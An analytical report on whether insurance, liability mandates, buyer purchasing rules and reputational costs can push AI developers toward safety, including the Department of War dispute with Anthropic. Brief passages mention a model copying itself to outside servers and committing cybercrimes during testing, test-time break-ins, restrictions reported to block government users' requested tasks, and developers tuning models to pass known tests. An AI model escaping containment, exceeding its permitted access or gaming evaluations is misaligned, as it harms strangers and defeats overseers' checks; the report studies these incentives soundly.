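Trout finds that insurers can do little to improve safety when the victims are a firm's own customers, because customers can buy elsewhere. Insurers can do more when accidents hurt outsiders, and most when those accidents are rare and enormous. Managers who stay a few years have little reason to prevent a disaster that may happen once in several decades, and people tend to ignore very small probabilities.

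Trout thinks frontier AI has most of these problems, including the race for market share, the ease of copying safety research, and the winner's curse. The winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Similarly, the company most willing to build a powerful AI system quickly may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Companies learn to correct such errors when accidents are frequent, but not when the first accident is a catastrophe. An insurer that would have to pay for the catastrophe has a reason to estimate the risk more soberly.

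The next step is to ask whether insurers will make the effort, which depends on four things:

| | Insurers tend to reduce harm | Insurers tend to do little |
|---|---|---|
| **Policyholder** | Large companies that keep good records | Consumers and small businesses |
| **Risk** | Rare, very costly accidents under a large policy | Small, frequent losses, or harm that appears decades later |
| **Insurer** | Specialists, and mutuals, which belong to their policyholders | Generalists, and public funds with a fixed fee |
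| **Market** | One insurer or a few | Many insurers competing on price |

Insurers usually enter new markets by selling small policies, waiting for claims and adjusting the price. They can't safely wait for claims when a policy is so large that one claim could bankrupt them. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones.

Pollution insurance offers some evidence for this part of the test. In the studies that Trout collects, insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made firms more careless and at best helped slightly, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks reduced the harm. But insurers can tell a safe tank from a dangerous one because engineers have long known why tanks leak, and nobody can yet reliably tell a safe AI model from a dangerous one.

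### A narrow mandate for catastrophes

Trout does not expect a useful market to appear without help, because developers underrate the risk and insurers have almost no loss data or court decisions to work from. Trout proposes a law requiring a few frontier developers to insure against named catastrophes, with coverage of perhaps $2 billion or more. Insurers could not exclude harms such as the failure of critical infrastructure or the use of chemical and biological weapons. Only insurers with high financial-strength ratings would qualify.

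Trout would also bar pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. The largest technology companies would otherwise insure themselves, and no outsider would examine their precautions or price their risks.

Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few of them to sell cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at an annual price of about 6 to 10 percent of the policy's limit, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for typical cyber policies. Probably nobody would sell cover much above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual and threaten that, if they did not, it would set up a joint underwriting association, a pool that insurers can be compelled to join. Developers could lend engineers to the mutual, which would inspect its members and pay for shared safety research.

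A looser law could achieve very little. Trout expects that if many AI companies had to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them, and spend little on inspection.

Even under the stricter law, the premium would be too small to change a developer's behaviour. At 6 to 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, about one day of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The difference between a careful and a careless developer's premiums would be smaller still. The mandate would have to change behaviour through inspections, policy conditions and insurers' power to refuse cover.

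A mutual might misuse that power, because its members would be the firms racing each other. They would have good reason to stop a rival from risking their money, but they would also profit from delaying the rival's release even when it was safe. An independent board and published standards would reduce this danger, and the firms would probably need the antitrust protection that Friedman suggested for shared safety agreements. Trout claims only that insurers can set a minimum level of safety.

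Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, one of several start-ups that offer AI cover or help insurers price it. Compulsory insurance might enlarge the company's market. According to LawAI, Trout finished the research before joining, and the company did not fund it.

### Doubts from cyber insurance

The American scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are much less hopeful. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) looks at insurance against hacking and data breaches, which also covers a new, fast-changing technology.

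Cyber insurers struggled from the start to learn how often attacks happened and what they cost. Companies mostly had no duty to report attacks other than breaches of personal data, and they kept quiet for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity, as LawAI explains. An AI developer has the same reasons to hide a near miss. Past losses may also be a poor guide to future ones, since the attackers and the technology keep changing.

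According to Trout's summary, Schwarcz and Wolff find that cyber insurers base premiums largely on easily verified facts, such as a company's size and industry. Two companies of the same size can therefore pay similar premiums even if one is much more careful. This resembles the flat premium in the example, which removes the penalty for cutting safety. Schwarcz and Wolff also find that insurers hired lawyers who kept evidence of security failures hidden, which reduced the insurers' losses but made further attacks more likely.

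Trout grants that pricing an individual AI company's risk will be hard, but argues that a government agency would find it hard too. Insurers can still demand specific precautions when they cannot price them. A crude premium that rises with a company's size could also discourage the company from deploying too much, too soon, even if it did not make each deployment safer. In a race, this would matter only if the premium were large, and a premium of about a day's revenue would be too small.

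Trout also argues that cyber insurers have priced their risks well overall. In 2017, two worldwide attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of the premiums they collected. Payouts rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes mainly to the pandemic, and have since returned to their earlier level. But insurers can make a profit by charging everyone enough and excluding the worst losses, so their profits are not evidence that insured companies became harder to hack. Trout concedes that the figures are also weak evidence of how well insurers price each customer's risk.

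The doubts extend beyond cyber insurance. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham, a law professor, argue that competition weakens an insurer's reasons to prevent losses. If an insurer spends money making a factory safer, a competitor can offer the owner a cheaper policy the next year and benefit from the lower risk. Schwarcz and Abraham agree with Trout that specialist insurers can do better. Trout's proposed monopoly would largely solve the competition problem, but a single insurer would have less reason to keep its prices down.

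Even a diligent insurer can miss a danger that nobody has thought of. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, but insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not, and took heavy losses. Trout suggests requiring AI insurers to search systematically for new threats, which would help with dangers that someone can at least describe.

### The nuclear precedent

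A government can create cover that insurers refuse to sell, as the United States did for nuclear power. In the industry's early days, no company would insure a reactor. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited operators' liability and promised federal money above what private insurers would pay. The nuclear industry later took over most of the government's share.

American law requires two layers of cover for nuclear accidents. Since January 2024, the owner of a large reactor has had to buy $500 million of liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of about $25 million. With more than 90 reactors, the two layers total roughly $16 billion. Operators aren't liable beyond that, and Congress would have to decide what to do about further losses. A nuclear accident as costly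 as Hurricane Katrina would cost almost eight times the limit.

American Nuclear Insurers, which sells the first layer of insurance, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants regularly and adjusts each plant's premium according to an engineering score. Trout treats it as a model of what a specialist insurer can do.

The second layer instead spreads the cost of an accident across all reactors. Suppose an accident costs $10 billion. The insurer pays $500 million, and the remaining $9.5 billion comes to about $100 million per reactor. If the operator that had the accident owns one reactor, it would pay about 1 percent of the harm, the same as a careful one-reactor operator on the other side of the country. This barely penalizes carelessness. The operator has other reasons for care, because an accident would destroy a plant worth billions and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down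 a plant that breaks its rules.

Five AI developers could copy the second layer, but at $166 million each they would raise only $830 million. To match the nuclear industry's $16 billion, each would have to promise $3.2 billion, which the largest could afford. Copying the inspections would be harder, because AI inspectors lack the settled body of engineering that nuclear inspectors check against. Nuclear operators also face much less temptation to hurry, since a power company does not win a $100 billion market by starting its reactor a month before its neighbour.

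### The insurance market in 2026

For several years, many insurers covered AI accidents without planning to. Their ordinary policies did not mention AI, so a claim caused by a chatbot was like any other claim. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that insurers call this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" losses that surprised them about twenty years ago. Insurers fear that one faulty system could produce thousands of identical claims at once.

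They have begun to write exclusions, clauses stating that a policy does not pay for a named kind of loss. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages property. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three versions:

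- One excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel.
- A narrower one excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- Another excludes bodily injury and property damage caused by a business's products or completed work.

The broadest exclusion applies to losses "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as any trained model able to create content such as text, images or code. Lyons expects disputes over what those words cover. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions. In July it was still unclear how many customers would receive them, because insurers usually change a policy's terms at renewal. Exclusions may also be hard to enforce. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) gives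 the example of a cyberattack in which nobody can prove whether the attacker used AI.

The exclusions mainly affect everyday accidents. According to Trout, policies already left out most catastrophes, because they usually exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

Besides Trout's employer, LawAI names Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch as companies selling insurance made for AI. EconoFact finds that most of the new policies are fairly limited and that some cover risks a customer's existing policies may already have covered. The new policies' effect on safety will depend on whether these insurers test a system before they cover it.

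The leading developers have much less cover than they might need. OpenAI obtained up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, according to a 2025 Financial Times report described in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, though Semafor notes that sources disputed the figure. Asianet Newsable reports that Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, said insurers did not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide AI models and could not afford many linked losses at once from a single provider's mistake. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims, and Anthropic was already using some of its own funds for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

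### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. The company said its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). It added that individual insurers, and perhaps even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

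If insurers lack the capacity to cover AI risk, a government can pool their money or cover losses they cannot, as it did for nuclear reactors. But more money will not help insurers distinguish a careful developer from a careless one if they lack the expertise, and they will keep charging both about the same.

A prospectus lists every risk that shareholders might later sue over, so its warnings are not forecasts. But the part about insurance matches what Aon and Trout say. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, the company also disclosed that insuring its directors and officers is becoming more expensive and that it has promised some indemnities without a cap. An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's losses or legal bills.

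Anthropic also said it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if its evaluations show that a model needs more testing, and warned that this could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, as EconoTimes reports. In the $100 billion race, the equivalent loss is the lead a firm gives up when its rival cuts safety and it does not. No insurer compensates a developer for losing that lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the filing to mean that the company will not slow down on its own beyond accepting outside evaluators. A month later, however, Anthropic delayed training its next model and called for mandatory checks on AI, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*.

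### Proposals to bring insurers back

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes four government policy interventions to develop a strong American market in which insurance speeds up AI adoption instead of slowing it (*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, September 2026).

A shortage of data, which also held back cyber insurers, is one obstacle to such a market. EconoFact argues that disclosure rules could widen the range of AI risks that insurers can price. But if insurers learned only how often AI systems fail, they could sell more policies at the same price to every developer, which would weaken the penalty for cutting safety. If they also learned whose model had failed and which precautions that developer had skipped, they could charge careless developers more. Developers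 will be reluctant to supply that information, so reporting would probably have to be compulsory.

### Who pays when insurers withdraw

The effect of losing insurance depends on who loses it. A rich developer that loses its own cover has to pay for its accidents itself, so if it had been paying a flat premium, losing the policy restores the penalty for cutting safety. This effect is small because the policies are small. If cutting safety raised the annual chance of a claim for all of OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover by five percentage points, the expected loss would rise by $15 million a year. Anthropic, which has $131 billion on hand according to Mowshowitz, could pay for most accidents without an insurer. If a start-up with few assets lost its cover, its victims would bear whatever it could not pay.

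Most of the new exclusions, however, apply to ordinary businesses that use AI. Suppose a delivery company with assets of $20 million uses an AI system that causes $100 million of harm to others. If its insurance policy is large enough, the victims receive the full $100 million. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the AI's developer. If the insurer has a 10 percent chance of success, the developer's expected cost is $10 million.

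If the policy excludes AI, the delivery company pays $20 million and goes bankrupt. The victims can sue the developer for the other $80 million, but with the same 10 percent chance of success, the developer expects to pay only $8 million. The delivery company bears $20 million, the victims bear about $72 million, and the developer's expected cost falls slightly. It could fall further, because injured people often have less money than an insurer for a long lawsuit.

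The developer's cost rises if its customers react. A delivery company that knows it has no cover may refuse to use the system, pay less for it, or demand an indemnity from the developer. If the indemnity is uncapped, the developer could owe the whole $100 million. Large customers can demand such terms more easily than small ones. When insurers withdraw, the losses from small businesses' use of AI are therefore the most likely to stay with the businesses and the people they injure.

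## What buyers can require before they buy

Buyers can also adopt a purchasing rule in advance, refusing to buy from any developer that skips certain precautions. This reduces what developers gain by cutting safety, because a developer that fails the rule is certain to lose those sales, even if its product never hurts anyone or no victim sues.

In the $100 billion race, a firm that cuts safety would have to lose 29 percent of the prize to reach the lower threshold and 40 percent to reach the upper one. These figures assume that the refused sales disappear, but a buyer that rejects one AI system will often buy another. Suppose buyers who account for 30 percent of the prize refuse careless firms and buy from a careful one instead, even if it came second. The payoffs are then:

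| | Rival keeps safety | Rival cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps safety** | $50bn | $51bn |
| **Firm cuts safety** | $49bn | $35bn |

Keeping safety is worthwhile in both cases, although 30 percent is well below the usual upper threshold. A $30 billion fine would not have this effect, because the money would go to the government rather than the careful rival. The rule works only if the second-place firm has a product these buyers can use.

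### Harm to the buyer and harm to strangers

Buyers have the most reason to use this power to protect themselves. Trout separates accidents that hurt a firm's customers from those that hurt other people. For example, a firm's AI coding agent might introduce a bug that shuts down a customer's systems, or a model might copy itself to outside servers during testing and commit cybercrimes against strangers.

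Suppose a developer sells a coding agent to banks. One fault occasionally destroys the banks' own records, which costs them $50 million a year. Another lets criminals use the agent to attack other companies, which costs those companies $50 million a year. Each fault would cost $20 million a year to fix. Banks that know about both faults will pay up to $50 million a year more for an agent that leaves their records alone, so the developer fixes that fault. They will pay nothing extra to protect the other companies. If the victims could recover a tenth of their losses from the banks, the banks would value the second fix at $5 million a year, still less than the $20 million it would cost.

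Economists have used this reasoning to argue that competition can partly or wholly replace liability when the victims are customers. Trout finds that later work supports a more limited claim. Firms tend to take less care when customers can see less of a product's safety. If the banks thought there was only a 30 percent chance that the first fix worked, they would pay $15 million for it, and the developer would fix neither fault. A firm's concern for its reputation can make up for some of this missing information, but less so as the number of competitors grows. Competition can also discourage safety research, because each firm has fewer sales over which to spread the cost. When rival products are close substitutes, however, firms may compete so hard on safety that they overspend on it.

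Some buyers want to use AI in ways that harm other people. Askell and colleagues give the example of facial recognition, which a customer could use to invade people's privacy or suppress political speech. Safeguards against such uses may cost a developer more than they bring in. Microsoft therefore called for regulation that would require every company to invest in these safeguards.

### What business contracts can do

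Large businesses are in a good position to bargain. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that enterprises provided 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and that more than 1,000 customers had contracts worth over $1 million a year. If enterprises also accounted for 80 percent of the prize, customers making up about 36 percent of enterprise sales would have to refuse a careless developer to reach the lower threshold, and customers making up half would have to refuse to reach the upper one. No single customer comes close to either share, so reaching them would take similar requirements from many buyers.

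An indemnity can make a developer pay for harm to third parties, but only if those parties can sue the buyer. Copyright is the clearest case, because authors and artists can sue a business that publishes copied material. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to defend business customers against such claims, and Microsoft made its promise conditional on customers keeping its content filters on. If a criminal uses a developer's model in a cyberattack, the victims usually cannot sue the model's other customers, so those customers have no reason to ask for an indemnity against such attacks.

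A warranty is a promise about the product, such as that it will work as described. Standard terms for AI services often disclaim any warranty that a model's output is accurate, and cap the seller's liability at roughly a year's fees. Under such a cap, a customer that pays $1 million a year and loses $30 million to a faulty system recovers at most about $1 million. Larger customers can negotiate better terms, but a capped warranty barely changes what a developer gains by being first.

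Audit rights let a customer, or an auditor it chooses, inspect the seller's records or test the system. An audit could uncover dangers to anyone, but a bank's auditors, for example, will look mainly for dangers to the bank.

A certificate saves each buyer from doing its own inspection. ISO 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks that the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its own procedures. An ISO 42001 certificate does not show that a particular model is safe. AIUC-1, which Trout's employer launched in 2025, applies to AI agents and combines a policy review with repeated technical tests. Its requirements include safeguards against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, so it covers some harm to strangers.

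Trout argues that insurers are credible certifiers because they lose money if a product they approved causes an accident. An auditor that only collects a fee has less to lose, and a developer can look for a lenient one. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company earns money from both certification and insurance, so it has the incentives of both a fee-paid auditor and an insurer.

Business contracts are mostly confidential, so it is hard to tell how many sales depend on these terms. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic have all obtained ISO 42001 certificates, which is some indirect evidence of demand, since they would have little reason to do so if customers ignored the certificates. But once every large seller has the certificate, it no longer helps a buyer choose between them.

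### Governments as buyers

Governments buy on behalf of the public, so they could require protection for third parties as well as for themselves. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. One requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and provide human oversight. A system is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. If a system does not comply, the agency must stop using it.

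Under the other memorandum, agency contracts must bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and must protect agencies from becoming dependent on one vendor. In December 2025, OMB added requirements for language models, following an executive order by President Trump against "woke AI". Vendors must meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and a vendor that breaks these terms may have to pay for the removal of its system.

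California's 2024 guidelines require state agencies to assess the risks of generative AI before buying it. Companies bidding for state contracts must disclose any generative AI in what they offer.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to score a system's likely impact before using it, and to publish the result. At the two highest of the four impact levels, a human must make the final decision. A department that licenses proprietary software must also keep the right to examine and test it, a right many private customers lack.

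These rules mainly protect the government and the people whose cases it decides. They do much less for someone injured by a criminal who bought the same model. The contracts are also small compared with Anthropic's revenue. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Even the full amount would come to $100 million a year, about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. In August 2025, Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1.

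A government has far more influence if its purchasing rules also bind its contractors. The Department of War tried to impose such a rule in 2026, but it did so to punish an AI developer for keeping restrictions on its product.

### The Department of War and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The defence department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, which existed only in the contract.

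In autumn 2025, the US Department of Defense asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance, which both put people other than the buyer at risk. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

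In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

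The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Anthropic said the government had never before publicly applied the supply chain label to an American company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater".

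The formal designation, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. The company's chief executive wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that it applied only to Claude's use as a direct part of the department's contracts, leaving most customers unaffected. Even so, more than 100 enterprise customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared that the full ban would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue. Even $5 billion would be only about 7 percent of a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate.

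Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it wanted.

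The federal appeals court in Washington took a different view of the designation under a 2018 supply chain law, and in April it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. The court was unsure how much money Anthropic would lose and noted some evidence that Anthropic's refusal had helped the company commercially, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The majority found that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support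 for AI regulation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

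In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a serious argument for the department's position, which is that a military cannot plan around an essential AI supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Elected officials, unlike a company, answer to voters for military decisions. This argument supports buying from someone else, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but it does not justify telling contractors to stop unrelated business with Anthropic.

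By June, the department said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026). Anthropic could afford the loss, and it kept both limits. But in its prospectus, it warned investors that the government's actions and attitudes towards it could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

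Limiting how customers may use a model reduces a developer's sales, whereas a safety test mainly takes time. In the $100 billion race, though, a buyer that refuses to buy from careful firms makes either precaution more expensive. If that buyer accounts for a tenth of the prize, a careful winner earns $90 billion, while a careless one still earns $100 billion before any penalty. The lower threshold rises from $28.6 billion to $35.7 billion and the upper threshold from $40 billion to $46 billion. Courts, insurers and other customers would have to impose the difference.

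### How purchasing rules fail

A developer can meet a purchasing rule without becoming any safer. If buyers require a certificate of good management, a firm in a hurry can document its procedures and still shorten the tests those procedures describe. Requirements for particular test results are harder to meet with paperwork alone, but a developer can tune a model to pass a test it knows in advance.

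Buyers also have trouble checking what developers tell them. Askell and colleagues compare AI models to aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot judge. Expert buyers face a similar difficulty. At the appeals court hearing in Anthropic's case, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, and Judge Lin found nothing in the government's record explaining why such tests were not enough. If a buyer distrusts every model equally, a developer gains no advantage with that buyer by taking more care than its rivals.

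If buyers' checks are imperfect, a rule has to cover more of the market. If buyers detect 60 percent of the firms that cut safety, the rule must cover 48 percent of the prize to reach the lower threshold and 67 percent to reach the upper one, assuming that refused sales disappear.

Waivers have a similar effect. Under OMB's rules, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a high-impact system if applying it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. If buyers waived a rule for a third of the sales it covered, the rule would have to cover 43 percent of the prize to reach the lower threshold. The effect also depends on why buyers grant waivers. In the example where buyers control 30 percent of the prize, if they buy from a careless firm only when no careful firm exists, a firm facing a careless rival still does slightly better by keeping safety ($51 billion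 against $50 billion). But if they also grant a waiver whenever the careless firm's product is better, the rule no longer costs a careless winner anything.

Buyers who want the newest capabilities have a strong reason to grant that kind of waiver. Federal agencies began cutting off Anthropic's Claude on 27 February over a contract dispute, not a safety failure. On 7 April, less than two weeks after Judge Lin blocked the ban, Anthropic announced a programme to use its new Mythos model for cyber defence. The judge cites news reports from around that time that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it, and White House officials were soon discussing ways to work with the company. A developer that expects its customers to return once it has the best model will not count their refusal to buy as a full loss.

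## What a safety failure costs in sales, reputation and investment

Even buyers who never wrote a purchasing rule can leave a developer after an accident, and investors can pay less for its shares. A reputational cost is what a firm loses because people trust it less, on top of any damages, fines and higher premiums. It is the part of C, the expected cost of cutting safety, that is hardest to measure.

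### How to measure a reputational cost

Comparing revenue before and after an accident can hide the accident's cost in a fast-growing market. Suppose an AI developer sells $10 billion of services in one quarter and would have sold $12 billion in the next, but has an accident and sells $11 billion. Its revenue has grown by 10 percent, but the accident has cost it $1 billion in sales.

Nobody can observe the $12 billion, so analysts estimate it from a similar firm that had no accident. They take the growth at that firm and subtract the growth at the firm that had the accident. This gives the right answer only if the accident left the other firm's sales alone:

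| What happens to the rival | Rival's next quarter | Estimated cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accident doesn't affect it | $12bn | $1bn | $1bn |
| It picks up half the lost sales | $12.5bn | $1.5bn | $1bn |
| Customers trust it less too | $11.5bn | $0.5bn | $1bn |

Share prices give a faster measure. In an event study, analysts estimate how much a company's shares would have moved that day given the market's movement, and attribute the remaining change to the news. If the market rises 1 percent and a share that usually follows it falls 3 percent, the news cost shareholders 4 percent. That figure includes the damages and fines investors expect, so analysts subtract those to find the reputational loss.

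A loss of trust can also raise a firm's cost of capital, the return it must offer investors for new money. If its share price falls, it must give up more ownership for each dollar it raises by selling shares.

### What crashes cost airlines

In a 1988 event study in the American Economic Review, Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman examined 74 fatal accidents at US airlines between 1960 and 1985. The average airline lost about 1 percent of its market value after a crash, or roughly $4.5 million in 1985 dollars, far less than the harm the crash had done. Insurers paid most of the damages, so the fall mainly reflected other costs, such as lost business.

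They also looked at passenger numbers. Before the government deregulated fares and routes in 1978, a crash had little visible effect on an airline's traffic. After deregulation, an airline lost an average of about 15 percent of one month's traffic following a crash, though there were too few crashes to estimate the loss precisely.

An AI developer whose model injures strangers may lose less from an accident than an airline, because the people an airline puts at risk are mostly its customers. But suppose an accident also cost Anthropic 1 percent of its value, which was about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. The loss would be $17.5 billion. If cutting safety made the accident 5 percentage points more likely, the expected cost would be about $900 million, well below the lower threshold of $28.6 billion in the $100 billion race. A company worth $1.75 trillion is presumably racing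 for a larger prize, which would raise the threshold.

Reputational losses also have the same limit as damages, since a firm that loses every customer loses at most the prize. If its victims also sue, the money that would have compensated them is already gone.

### Customers after the 2026 break-ins

Anthropic's shares did not trade until November, so nobody can run an event study on the break-ins it disclosed between July and September 2026. The best public sales figures come from Ramp, a corporate card and bill-payment company that can see which AI developers its US business customers pay.

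The table shows the share of those customers paying each developer. July's figures come from *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, and October's come from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), by Ramp's economist. Subtracting the monthly changes that each source reports gives the June and September figures.

| | June | July | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
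| Anthropic | 42.4% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 44.8% |
| OpenAI | 39.5% | 39.7% | 40.6% | 40.6% |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 3.1% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 6.3% |

Anthropic gained 1.1 points in July, only 0.2 points in August and September together, and 1.1 points again in October. At its July pace it would have reached 45.7 percent in September, 2 points more than it did. OpenAI finished September about 0.4 points ahead of its own July pace. Adding the two gaps gives an estimated loss of 2.4 points, or about 5 percent of the customers Anthropic would otherwise have had.

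Several other causes could explain the gap:

- OpenAI is a poor comparison firm, because it disclosed incidents too. By mid-September it had reported several and published a plan for disclosing future ones, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*.
- July was an unusual month. A government order had taken Anthropic's Fable 5 model offline until 1 July, as IT之家's *7月美国AI消费* (2026) reports, and returning customers may have swelled the July gain.
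- Fable was expensive, and Anthropic kept its users' data for 30 days. Kharazian blamed these two things for the model's weak sales, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*.

The table also counts customers, not how much they spend. Kharazian finds that 1 percent of businesses supply 80 percent of the revenue, so losing a few large customers would hardly change the table's figures.

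Revenue is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic's growth slowed when the whole market did. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz, down from about 144 percent in the previous quarter, according to Fortune. Growth in AI spending among Ramp's customers fell from 42 percent in July to 1.5 percent across August and September, according to *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), SnipVote's AI-written summary of a TechCrunch report. Price cuts alone took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth.

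There are no usable figures for Google and Meta. Both are publicly traded, but they earn most of their money from advertising, so the effect of a break-in during a test would be hard to see in their financial results.

### Anthropic's public offering

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had filed a confidential draft for a share sale, two months before it first disclosed the incidents. Although the incidents could have delayed the sale or lowered the price, the company sold its shares at $83, above its initial range (Manasvi, 2026, *Anthropic IPO breaks records, raises $81.3 billion at $83 per share*). They closed at $97.17 on 19 November, the first day of trading (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). Buyers had ample warning of the risks, since the prospectus had 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, by Mills's count.

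Investors also paid more for each dollar of revenue than they had before the incidents. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) puts the last private valuation, $965 billion, at 20.5 times annualised revenue. The first-day value was about 26 times the third-quarter rate. However, it fell short of $2 trillion, a level that prediction-market traders in early September had given a 60 percent chance of being reached. The last disclosure, slower growth and market sentiment could each explain the shortfall.

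A modest loss of trust would have cost the company little. If it had lowered the share price by 5 percent, the company would have had to issue about 52 million more shares, worth about $4.3 billion, to raise the same money.

Eleven days after the listing, Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety. Its shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise added roughly $260 billion to the company's value. The announcement may not have caused it, since this was only the stock's seventh day of trading. Still, the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that shareholders always punish a delay.

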